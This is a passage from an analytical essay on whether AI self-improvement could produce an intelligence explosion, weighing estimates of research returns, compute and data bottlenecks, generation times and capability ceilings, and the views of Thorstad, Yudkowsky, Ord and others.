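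Estimates of r may be more uncertain than either side allows. Each one divides growth in efficiency by growth in effort, and Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some dubious statistical assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten. An error of a factor of two would turn an r of 1.4 into 0.7. The paper also suggests that much of the measured progress may come from better data, or from a few innovations that help more in larger training runs. These innovations would help less in the model's scenario, where the stock of chips is fixed.

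### How far growth would go before returns fall

So far λ and β have been constants, but in practice r should fall as software approaches the best that any program could do on given hardware. An r above 1 today therefore implies acceleration only for a while. Cunningham and colleagues make the same point about their elasticities, and add that even a temporary self-sustaining acceleration would be notable.

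How long progress accelerates depends heavily on how far software is from its efficiency limit. Suppose that r starts at 1.4 and falls by an equal amount with each doubling of efficiency until it reaches zero at the limit. If software can improve a millionfold in total, r drops below 1 and acceleration ends after about six doublings, when systems are about fifty times as efficient as at the start. If software can improve a trillionfold, acceleration lasts for eleven doublings, a gain of well over two thousandfold. In both cases, progress then gradually slows from a very high speed.

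In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) ran a model many times with different values for r, for the initial boost from automating AI research, and for the distance to the limits of software. They estimated about a 60% chance that automation would compress more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

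The distance to the limits is the weakest of these inputs. To estimate it, the researchers asked various people how software could become more efficient than the human brain and had them guess the size of the gains, then had others review the answers. In a reply to critics, one of the researchers agreed it was fair to say that the true uncertainty is far greater than the range in the model. A wider range would put more probability on very large explosions, and presumably on small ones too.

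### Thorstad's case for scepticism

David Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* is the most thorough philosophical attack on the growth assumptions. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that general intelligence is a coherent notion and that machines may approach the human level. He gives five reasons to doubt that a long period of accelerating growth would follow and leave machines as far beyond people as people are beyond mice.

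Thorstad starts from the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence. Even exponential growth of 2% a year would take almost 350 years to raise intelligence a thousandfold, and many accounts of an explosion assume much faster growth. In a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. As a warning, Thorstad cites world population, which rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. A well-known model from 1960 extrapolated the accelerating growth to an infinite population in 2026, but in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

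Defenders can use the same example. Ord cites work by the economist Michael Kremer, who found that over about a million years the population's growth rate rose roughly in proportion to the number of people alive. Accelerating growth across many orders of magnitude therefore has a precedent, though a very slow one. Ord also observes that a model of runaway growth need only fit for a limited period. If AI capability levels off many orders of magnitude above its starting point, an intelligence explosion has still happened, even though the sceptic is right that growth ends. Thorstad's demand for strong evidence is reasonable for the hypothesis he attacks, but it has less force against an intelligence explosion in the weaker sense, which doesn't have to take machines as far as his mouse comparison does.

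Another reason an intelligence explosion may not happen is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research in today's money produced more than forty new drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. To the objection that AI researchers would be better at finding ideas, Thorstad replies that the remaining ideas would still be harder to find, whoever does the research. He adds that even a small decline in productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many rounds of self-improvement.

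Thorstad is right that replacing people with machines does not remove β. But in the AI loop, research progress also adds researchers, and their number compounds. With λ = 0.7 and β = 0.5, twenty doublings make the next one about a thousand times harder for a team of fixed size. Growth in the AI workforce multiplies its output by about 16,000 before accounting for the added difficulty, so progress is 16 times as fast as at the start. Thorstad acknowledges that many models of an explosion already include diminishing research productivity. His examples establish that β is above zero in many fields, but the dispute is about whether λ is larger than β.

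Thorstad's third reason is bottlenecks. If a laboratory can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process can become at most ten times faster. This would cap the speed of AI research if experiments, for example, could not go any faster. The usual reply is that AI systems would also work on the slow tenth, or find ways to need less of it. The strength of this reply depends on which inputs research cannot do without.

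The fourth argument concerns physical limits. Transistors are now only about ten times as wide as an atom, they produce heat that is hard to remove, and new chip factories cost billions. Thorstad infers that any route to better AI will eventually meet such limits. That is hard to dispute, but his evidence is about hardware, and the loop in the Jones model improves software on a fixed set of chips. Software has limits too, but nobody has measured how far away they are, so it is unclear whether they would prevent an explosion or only end one.

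### Whether more computing means more intelligence

The last and most interesting of Thorstad's five reasons challenges the assumption that gains in computing become equal gains in intelligence. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues (2022), who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in performance in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Thorstad also points out that the number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent over that period.

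The argument is central to his criticism of Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) describes growth in intelligence as optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Optimization power is the amount of good design work that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the amount needed for one more unit of intelligence. In Bostrom's explosive scenario, optimization power rises in proportion to intelligence while recalcitrance falls in inverse proportion to it. He derives the falling recalcitrance by supposing, roughly in line with Moore's law, that systems double in capacity every 18 months with constant design effort. In Jones's terms, Bostrom sets λ to 1 and β to 0.

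Thorstad objects that the effort behind Moore's law rose 18-fold rather than staying constant. This correction is fair but small. It implies a β of about 0.2 for chips, so growth would be proportional to intelligence to the power of 1.8 instead of 2, which is still explosive. Thorstad concludes that the recalcitrance of hardware has been increasing, which is true of the effort per doubling. But Bostrom defines recalcitrance as effort per unit, and each doubling adds twice as many units as the one before. By his definition, the recalcitrance of hardware fell by a factor of more than 100,000. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends almost entirely on the claim that intelligence lags far behind hardware.

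How much that claim proves depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic. A lead of 400 rating points means the stronger player should score ten times as much as the weaker one, and a lead of 800 means a hundred times as much, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Thorstad invites his opponents to name a plausible measure of intelligence that shows exponential growth. One candidate is the time horizon measured by the research organization METR, which is the length of task that AI systems can complete. It has grown roughly exponentially for several years. Thorstad could answer that task length is not intelligence either, and Cunningham and colleagues agree that the measure has flaws.

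Modelling the feedback loop requires a measure of research effort, not of intelligence. If each doubling of efficiency added the same fixed amount of effort, progress would eventually slow for any β above zero, and Thorstad's fifth reason would rule out an explosion. A laboratory can avoid this by using the extra efficiency to run twice as many copies of the same system, which doubles its research effort even if no copy becomes cleverer. But Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year students could together replace an outstanding researcher, which suggests that the copies may be unable to find improvements that need more talent than any of them has.

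Thorstad's criticism of Chalmers relies on the same gap between intelligence and the ability to improve AI. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis, which is about intelligence, with the example of Turing, in which a small difference in design capacity led to a large difference in the systems designed. Thorstad replies that intelligence and design capacity are not the same, because many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. Turing was also unusually good at design, and it is not obvious that his lead was small. Chalmers can restate his thesis in terms of design capacity alone, but the example doesn't support that version, because Turing's machines had little or no capacity to design anything. Thorstad also raises the objection from the first section, that one early success is weak evidence about many later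 rounds.

### Yudkowsky's evidence from evolution

Eliezer Yudkowsky looked for evidence over a longer period. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute a decade before Thorstad's paper, he asked what returns a mind would get from reinvesting its abilities in improving itself. He treated the question as open but thought the available evidence favoured returns large enough for an intelligence explosion.

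One of his arguments is that records such as Moore's law reflect what people achieved with brains that stayed the same. If the engineers had been running on their own chips, they would have thought faster with each generation, and the historical curve would have been much steeper. This is a good reply to anyone who extends a trend from human research directly into a period of automated research. However, the Jones model already includes this effect through L = C·A. The result still depends on whether λ exceeds β, and the thought experiment does not give a value for either.

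Yudkowsky's other main argument comes from human evolution. Over a few million years, our ancestors' brains grew to three to four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and their descendants built a technological civilization. Natural selection did not become more effective during this time, and successive gains do not seem to have taken longer and longer. Yudkowsky infers that the returns to improving minds did not diminish sharply over this range. Unlike the Turing example, this argument covers a long series of improvements.

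In Jones's terms, evolution resembles a research staff of fixed size, so its record is evidence about β. But an explosion requires more than the absence of a slowdown. If constant effort yields a constant gain per million years, β is 1, and since λ is at most 1, r cannot exceed 1 and growth would be exponential at best. Yudkowsky's argument works only if the gains increased over time, which fossils cannot easily confirm because they preserve skull size but not cognitive ability. He also recognized a selection effect. Only a species that evolved high intelligence can look back at the record, so people would find a history of success even if most such lineages had stalled.

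## Shortages of compute, data and human judgement

The estimates of r in the last section treat researchers as the only input to research. But AI researchers also need compute to test their ideas, data to train models on, and good judgement about what to try. A shortage of any of these could stall a loop even if its estimated returns are high.

### Sandberg's list

In 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked a mailing list what would most limit how fast intelligence can amplify itself, and suggested seven candidates. Loosemore (2011) and Ben Goertzel, a fellow AI researcher, responded to each one in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable*. They assumed that somebody had already built a human-level AI able to understand its own design, and asked only whether it could become 100 or 1,000 times as intelligent.

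| Sandberg's candidate | Loosemore and Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| Economic growth rate, investment availability | Governments and companies would pour money into a working human-level AI, if only to stay ahead of rivals |
| Gathering empirical information | More intelligence would find faster ways to experiment |
| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware |
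| Hardware demands | If the AI needed a supercomputer, growth would start slowly and speed up as hardware got cheaper |
| Bandwidth | Research splits into parts that need little communication, and machines can exchange signals far faster than neurons |
| Light-speed lags | Brain signals are so slow that machines could be a thousand times faster before the speed of light mattered much |

Several of these answers rely on faster, cheaper or more plentiful hardware, which doesn't help a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. In their answer about experiments, Loosemore and Goertzel observed that companies complain about the shortage of good researchers rather than about how long experiments take. They thought it would be a strange coincidence if laboratories had reached the limits of talent and of experimental speed at the same time.

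It is less strange if laboratories budget sensibly. A manager who expects more from another experiment than from another researcher will move money into experiments until the two are about equally valuable. After that, a shortage of either holds the work back. AI companies already spend heavily on experiments. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimate that leading AI companies spend roughly two-thirds of their research budgets on compute and the rest on researchers.

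### The substitution formula

Economists use this formula to describe how well one input can replace another:

R = (a L^s + (1−a) E^s)^(1/s)

Here R is research effort, L is research labour (human or AI), and E is experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas. The weight a sets how much labour matters, and s sets how easily one input replaces the other. If s is 1, labour and compute are perfect substitutes, so enough of one always makes up for a lack of the other. If s is below zero, they are complements, like cooks and stoves in a restaurant, where a kitchen with one stove gains something from a second cook but very little from a twentieth.

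If a is 0.5 and L and E both start at 1, R also starts at 1. If labour then grows while compute stays the same and s is negative, L^s shrinks towards zero and R can never exceed 0.5^(1/s). This ceiling is 2 for s = −1 and 16 for s = −0.25. At s = 0 the formula becomes R = L^a E^(1−a), which has no ceiling.

| s | R with 2 times the labour | 10 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
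| 0 | 1.41 | 3.2 | 32 | No ceiling |
| −0.1 | 1.41 | 3.0 | 18 | 1,024 |
| −0.25 | 1.39 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| −0.4 | 1.38 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 1.33 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |

When R gets close to its ceiling, further AI workers add almost nothing. The laboratory is then like one with a human staff of fixed size, and its progress slows if ideas get any harder to find. A high r does not help, because r measures how much progress extra effort produces, and no extra effort is available.

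The answer therefore depends on s, which is very hard to measure. Forethought, a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, reports in its research note *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that economists' estimates of s for other parts of the economy range from −1.2 to −0.15. With equal weights, these imply ceilings between about 2 and 100. But these estimates often come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold. The top and bottom rows of the table differ by just 6% when labour doubles, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply labour by thousands or more.

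Compute can also prevent acceleration well before any ceiling matters. With a = 0.5, the first 1% of extra labour raises R by only 0.5%, so an r of 1.4 has the effect of an r of 0.7. Ho and Whitfill make this correction for s = 0, where there is no ceiling. Since labour is only about a third of research spending, they multiply their estimates of r by a third. Their central estimate for language models falls from about 1.9 to 0.6, and all their other estimates end up below 1.

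### Evidence from four AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate how well labour and compute can replace each other in frontier AI research. They collected data on staff, wages, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Not every company existed or had data for the whole period, so they had 27 observations, each for one company in one year.

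Over this period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies respond by using a lot more compute per employee, the two inputs are easy to substitute for each other. Whitfill and Wu measured the response as σ (sigma), the percentage by which compute per employee rises when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute. In terms of the formula, σ = 1/(1−s), so a σ above 1 means s is above zero and there is no ceiling.

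They estimated σ in two ways, which differ in what counts as the second input.

- **Research compute.** If the input is raw computing power, σ is 2.58, which corresponds to an s of about 0.6. Labour and compute are then good substitutes.
- **Frontier experiments.** If the input is the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its largest models, σ is −0.10. The model does not allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would make the inputs perfect complements. Extra researchers would then achieve nothing without more of these experiments.

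The results are opposite because the relevant prices moved in opposite directions. Compared with the cost of a researcher, a unit of compute became cheaper, but an experiment of near-frontier size became more expensive because companies' largest training runs grew so fast.

Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive. They cite the quality of the data and uncertainty about whether researchers need more experimental compute as training runs grow, which is the point on which the two estimates differ. The figures for research compute are especially weak. Whitfill and Wu assumed, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was one-third of training compute at every company in every year. Cunningham and colleagues quote a very different estimate from Epoch AI, that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute that year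 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

A wrong ratio would not matter if it were wrong by the same factor every year. If the true ratio changed, both estimates could be off, and the second could be badly off because it treats the number of frontier experiments as constant. The first estimate also fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 2.58 implies that the inputs are substitutes and 0.89 implies that they are complements.

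### Cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Forethought expects compute to be less of a bottleneck in AI research than machinery is in manufacturing, partly because better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments. L and E both double, so R doubles whatever the value of s. The ceiling disappears, and acceleration again requires only that r be above 1. Eth and Davidson make the same argument and note that past algorithmic improvements made experiments and training runs more efficient.

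This works only if researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed capability. If they have to test ideas on models close to the frontier, more efficient algorithms do not help, because the company will also use them to make its frontier models more capable. Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute. The world can therefore run fewer near-frontier experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that such experiments and labour are not perfect complements. It is weaker evidence against a milder bottleneck, because research staff grew quickly over the same years and may have made up for the fall in experiments.

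Another reply is that researchers can learn from small experiments. Whitfill and Wu allow for this with a factor x, which is 1,000 if an experiment at a thousandth of the frontier scale is as informative as a full-sized one. A fixed x, however large, does not change the conditions for an explosion. It raises the laboratory's initial research effort, but that effort still stops growing. The same is true of choosing experiments more carefully or stopping hopeless ones early. These methods can sustain acceleration only if AI systems keep getting better at them, and there is no room for improvement once a laboratory chooses its experiments perfectly.

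Forethought accepts that experiments will eventually limit progress but expects this to happen late, mainly because it finds a low ceiling on the speed-up implausible. It argues that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could redesign every part of the process, so a maximum speed-up below 10-fold is hard to believe and one below 30-fold somewhat hard to believe. That suggests an s between −0.2 and 0. This estimate is a judgement based on conversations with AI researchers, not a measurement. Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, software alone could bring the equivalent of a 100,000-fold increase in training compute within a year.

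### Improvements that pay off only at large scale

Small experiments are useful only if their results carry over to large models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the results often don't carry over for the improvements that mattered most. An earlier study had estimated that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together by less than a factor of ten. Even after adding other papers' estimates for improvements they had not tested, they could explain less than a 100-fold gain at small scale.

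Much of the rest appeared when the researchers compared designs at several sizes. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When this trend is extrapolated to the training runs of 2023, switching to an early form of the transformer reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 350. A better balance between model size and training data reduces it by a further factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88% of the gains that the study could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. The extrapolation is long, since none of the tested models had more than 30 million parameters (the numbers that a model learns).

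If this is right, estimates of r from those years are too high for a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips. Small experiments might also miss the best ideas. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better.

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show how much a shortage of compute could limit the gains from better algorithms. In their example, capability equals min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it from 100 to a million adds nothing. They accept that past progress favoured large training runs, but suggest this may be because companies that expected to have far more chips every year had little reason to look for methods that suit small ones. AI researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for such methods,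 as academic laboratories already do to some extent. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much they would find, because almost all the evidence comes from years in which compute was growing fast.

Ho and Whitfill want researchers to test these questions directly. One experiment would give research teams randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, which would show how far skill can make up for a shortage of compute. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford to do this at frontier scale. Cunningham and colleagues suggest using AI labour instead of human teams in the first experiment, or asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

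### Parts of the software that AI does not improve

Some bottlenecks are inside the software. Suppose that training a model takes two processes and that their compute costs add up. If A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, Cunningham and colleagues write the overall efficiency A as:

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start with an efficiency of 1, the total cost is 2. If AI then raises only A₂, to 10, the total cost falls to 1.1 and overall efficiency rises by 82%. Even if the second process cost nothing, the first would still cost 1, so A can at most double. This is the substitution formula again, with s = −1 and equal weights.

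Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They expect AI to help most where checking whether a change works takes few resources, such as making an existing model run faster, and least in designing new architectures. A process can also be close to its own limit from the start. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. At first, a spurt would look the same as the beginning of an explosion. Later, overall efficiency would rise only as fast as people improved the remaining process, unless AI learned to improve it or found a design that didn't need it.

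### Data

In a 2025 essay cited by Cunningham and colleagues, Beren Millidge argues that most apparent progress in algorithms is really progress in data. If he is right, an AI system that excelled at designing algorithms would be working on the less important part of the problem. Laboratories seem able to gain only once from removing poor text from the web pages that models learn from. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, because AI systems could help build the environments in which models practise tasks.

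The evidence on data's role in software progress is mixed. Gundlach and colleagues cite a large comparison in which most historical web datasets were within a factor of three of each other in training efficiency, a small difference compared with the total gains. However, the comparison also introduced a new dataset with a claimed tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another study, which found that most algorithmic progress lets models get more out of the same data. If so, the data shortage should ease as algorithms improve. Ho and Whitfill propose experiments that vary algorithms and data separately. They write that their estimate of the chance of an explosion could fall if most software progress turned out to come from better data.

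### Human judgement

Researchers often use "taste" to mean the ability to tell which problems and experiments are worth pursuing. If AI systems lack it, people have to supply it, and the number of people does not keep pace with improvements in the software. Cunningham and colleagues include this among their possible bottlenecks.

Tadepalli models the shortage of human judgement by splitting AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that only people can do. Even if AI labour is unlimited and the human staff concentrate on the tasks AI can't do, human labour still limits total research effort. In the baseline calibration, research effort can rise at most about sixfold if half of the tasks need people, and about 370-fold if a tenth of them do. An explosion therefore requires the human-only share to keep shrinking fast enough and AI labour to keep growing fast enough through better efficiency.

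Tadepalli uses the growth of METR's time horizon to estimate how quickly AI takes over the research work that only humans can do now. Under an assumed distribution of research work across short and long tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that still needs people. The estimated returns are 3.45 for this automation and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. These estimates are very uncertain. When Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of the draws. Only the efficiency returns fell short in 37%, and only the automation returns in 7%. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training.

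On these figures, human judgement is unlikely to be the main obstacle. But the model ranks tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and judgement does not fit that scale well. An experienced researcher might need ten minutes to see that a line of work is hopeless, and AI could fail at this long after it had mastered week-long programming tasks. Cunningham and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Anthropic, which compared its models with human researchers on decisions in AI research. Models from 2025 did better than the humans half of the time, and one tested in April 2026 did so 64% of the time. This is evidence of improving judgement about single decisions, but it is weaker evidence about choosing a whole research programme, where it may take years to find out who was right.

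### Economic growth that buys more chips

Companies can add to the chips they have. More capable AI earns them money, which they can spend on chips and data that make the next systems more capable. In the substitution formula, doubling experimental compute doubles the ceiling. Larger training runs would also bring back the improvements that help only at scale.

Tom Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek worked out the general theory of such economic feedback loops in a 2026 working paper, and Cunningham and colleagues apply it to AI. In the AI version, acceleration is self-sustaining if the strengths of three loops add up to more than 1. The first is the software loop, the second runs through income that pays for training compute and data, and the third runs through income that pays for compute to run experiments and AI researchers. If the software loop had a strength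 of 0.7 and the others 0.2 each, the total would be 1.1, and progress would accelerate even though the software loop alone would be too weak to sustain it. If the loop through training compute and data were strong enough, it could produce acceleration even if AI did not help with research.

This is the best reply to the compute objection, and part of it is already happening. AI companies use their growing revenue and investors' money to buy chips, and Cunningham and colleagues quote an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. But economic loops are slower than software loops because they require new factories, power stations and data centres, and opponents or regulators may stop some of these from being built.

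Spending on compute also cannot grow faster than the economy forever. If AI companies spent 1% of a country's output on compute and tripled the amount every year while output stayed the same, they would need the country's entire output in a little over four years. Spending could keep growing at that rate only if AI made the economy grow much faster, which would require AI to be very useful outside AI research.

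## The time each round takes and the ceiling on intelligence

A laboratory with all the chips, data and good judgement it could use would still need time for each improvement. A human or an AI has to design a change, train a model and test it before the new model can start on the next change. The length of each round, called the generation time, limits how fast intelligence can grow. If intelligence has a ceiling, the growth also has to end, and the height of the ceiling determines whether an explosion happens first.

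### Why continuous equations reach infinity so easily

Most models of the feedback loop, including the Jones model, treat improvement as continuous. At every instant, capability A rises at a rate that depends on A at that same instant. Ord writes the general form as dA/dt = f(A), where f can be any function that stays above zero, and asks how long A takes to become infinite. A small step dA takes a time of dA/f(A), so the whole climb from the starting level A₀ takes:

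t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity

Growth is singular if this total is finite. When f is a power of A, as in the Jones model, this depends only on the exponent. An exponent of exactly 1 gives exponential growth, while an exponent of 1.001 takes A to infinity at a finite date. In models of this kind, any growth faster than exponential is therefore singular.

If f(A) = A log A, the growth rate still rises without limit, but the integral is infinite, so A stays finite at all times. A grows as the exponential of an exponential. Starting from 10, it would reach about 520 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Ord thinks growth like this could occur if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred this equation to those that lead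 to infinity because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But few functions lie between exponential and singular growth, and Ord admits that even slight duplication of effort could push growth out of this range.

### Improvement in rounds

The range becomes much wider once the model includes rounds. Ord compares the loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If they are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, because the sound takes that long to reach the microphone. Those steps are short enough for a continuous model to work well, but many of the steps in AI research take months or years.

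If improvement happens in rounds, the equation becomes Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ), where n counts the completed rounds. If f(A) = A² and A starts at 1, the continuous version reaches infinity at time 1. When each round takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at time 1, and it reaches 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million in the next four rounds. This growth is also faster than any exponential, but A never becomes infinite, because each round adds a finite amount and only finitely many rounds fit into any fixed period.

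An infinite result at a finite date therefore requires infinitely many rounds before that date. If Tₙ is the length of round n and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, Ord's theorem is that growth is singular if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- **The Zeno condition.** The sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.
- **The boundlessness condition.** The sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … grows past every limit.

If the times of the rounds add up to a finite total, all the rounds are over by some fixed date, and if the gains are also unbounded, A has passed every finite level by then. If the times do not add up to a finite total, only finitely many rounds are complete on any date. If the gains are bounded, A stays below the bound even after infinitely many rounds.

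Meeting one condition cannot make up for failing the other. Ord illustrates this with two imaginary loops. In the first, round n takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. Growth is not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has no finite sum. In the second, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01, and adds only 1/n to A. The gains still have no finite sum, but the times add up to about 100.6, so A reaches infinity in a finite time.

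The comparison also shows that whether a loop is "singular" is a poor guide to how much growth anyone would live to see. If A starts at 1 in the loop that multiplies it by 2^A, four rounds take about two units of time and raise A to a number with 620 digits. The singular loop gains only about 516 in its first 100 units of time, and nearly all of its growth comes in the last 0.6 units.

### Solomonoff's doublings, with and without a floor

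In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described an explosion caused by shrinking generation times. In his scenario, computers double in speed every two years until AI researchers running on those computers take over the work of improving them. Each doubling then halves the time needed for the next, so infinitely many doublings would fit into four years, as in Yudkowsky's later example, described in the first section.

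The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the speed-up does not have to be exponential. The rounds still take a finite total time if the machines of generation n are n² times as fast as the originals, but not if they are only n times as fast.

Now suppose that no round can take less than a month. The first five rounds take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, or 46.5 months in total. The sixth would take about three weeks without the minimum, so it and every later round take a month. Growth then settles into one doubling a month, or about 4,100-fold a year. This is very fast, but it is exponential, so it does not become infinite in a finite time.

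| Shortest possible round | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Growth once rounds stop shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Just under 48 months | Just under 48 months | Infinite at 48 months |
| One month | 51.5 months | 61.5 months | 4,100-fold a year |
| Six months | 7 years | 12 years | Fourfold a year |

With a floor of one month, the laboratory gets its thousandfold gain less than four months later than it would with no floor. An outside observer would call this an intelligence explosion if the gains in speed made the systems correspondingly more capable. A floor of six months makes much more difference. Fourfold growth a year means doubling every six months. Training efficiency grew 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, an average of one doubling every nine months, mostly with human researchers.

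Whether a minimum time per round prevents an explosion depends on both how long each round takes and how much it achieves. If each six-month round brought a tenfold gain, the laboratory would improve a hundredfold a year.

### What sets the floor

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. The loops that could contribute to self-improvement take very different amounts of time. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the process that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, takes months. Improving a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it use tools and work through long tasks, can take seconds.

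The fastest loops change the least about the AI system. For example, an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold may find some improvements, but the model inside stays the same, so Ord expects the gains to run out. He thinks it likely that continued self-improvement could shorten any of these loops by a large factor, but that each would eventually reach a minimum time. Eth and Davidson suggest that AI systems could also speed up their own training, so that each generation arrives sooner than the last, but they do not claim that this could continue forever.

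A falling doubling time is easy to mistake for a falling generation time. If each round takes six months and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16, the doubling time falls from six months to three and then to one and a half, while the generation time stays at six months. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and the reinforcement learning that follows it.

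Even good data on generation times could not show that growth was going to be singular, because both of Ord's conditions concern infinite sums and later rounds can always offset early ones, whether slow or fast. Rising growth rates over a limited period are also weak evidence. In one of Ord's examples, a measure of intelligence grows by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third, and so on. After a year the measure would be about 310 times its starting value, but it never becomes infinite.

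### The phases of an explosion that never becomes infinite

If generation times have a floor and capability has a ceiling, Ord expects an explosion to go through phases:

0. People do the research, and capability grows exponentially at a human pace.
1. AI systems take over more of the work. Rounds get shorter, so the growth rate itself rises, and growth is faster than exponential.
2. Rounds reach their minimum length. Growth is exponential again, but at machine speed.
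3. Capability approaches its ceiling and levels off.

This sequence assumes that every round multiplies capability by the same factor. If each round instead added a fixed amount, growth in phase 2 would be linear. On Ord's account, the models that predict faster-than-exponential growth could be right about phase 1 and wrong about everything after it.

Phase 1 need not be quick. If the first round takes a year and each round is 10% shorter than the one before, a rate Ord uses as an illustration, it takes about nine years for rounds to shrink to a month. If each round is half as long as the one before, it takes less than two years.

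A minimum generation time rules out an intelligence explosion only under the strict definition that Cunningham and colleagues use. Under the wider definition, it just limits the explosion's speed. Some sceptics have also used the wider definition. *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) notes that the technological singularity would not be a mathematical singularity and that many of its proponents argue only for exponential growth. Ord adds that a tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would bring a decade of progress every year and many of the same dangers.

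In a July 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ord said self-improvement probably won't cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one credible. That judgement does not follow from his theorem, which is only about infinity.

### How a ceiling would show itself

A ceiling just above human level would prevent an explosion, as Vinge's Slow Zone does by authorial decree. A ceiling a million times higher would only end one. The simplest equation for growth under a ceiling K is the logistic equation:

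dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

The subtracted term barely slows growth while A is much smaller than K. When A is a hundredth of K, it grows at 99% of the rate it would have with no ceiling, and when A is a tenth of K, it grows at 90% of that rate. Steady growth is therefore evidence that a ceiling is not very close, but it gives almost no information about where the ceiling is.

In Ord's more general version, the subtracted term can be any function that starts near zero and eventually catches up with f(A). It could represent the lack of room for improvement as systems approach perfection. It could also represent the strain of a system's own size and complexity, in which case growth might stop well short of any optimum. In power-law models such as Jones's, by contrast, diminishing returns can slow progress more and more but never stop it.

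### Limits from physics

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist who works on the mathematical theory of intelligence, accepts in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) that physics probably rules out a singularity in the strict mathematical sense. He reports estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ operations a second, which can be compared with what physics allows.

| Limit | What physics allows | Compared with a human brain |
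|---|---|---|
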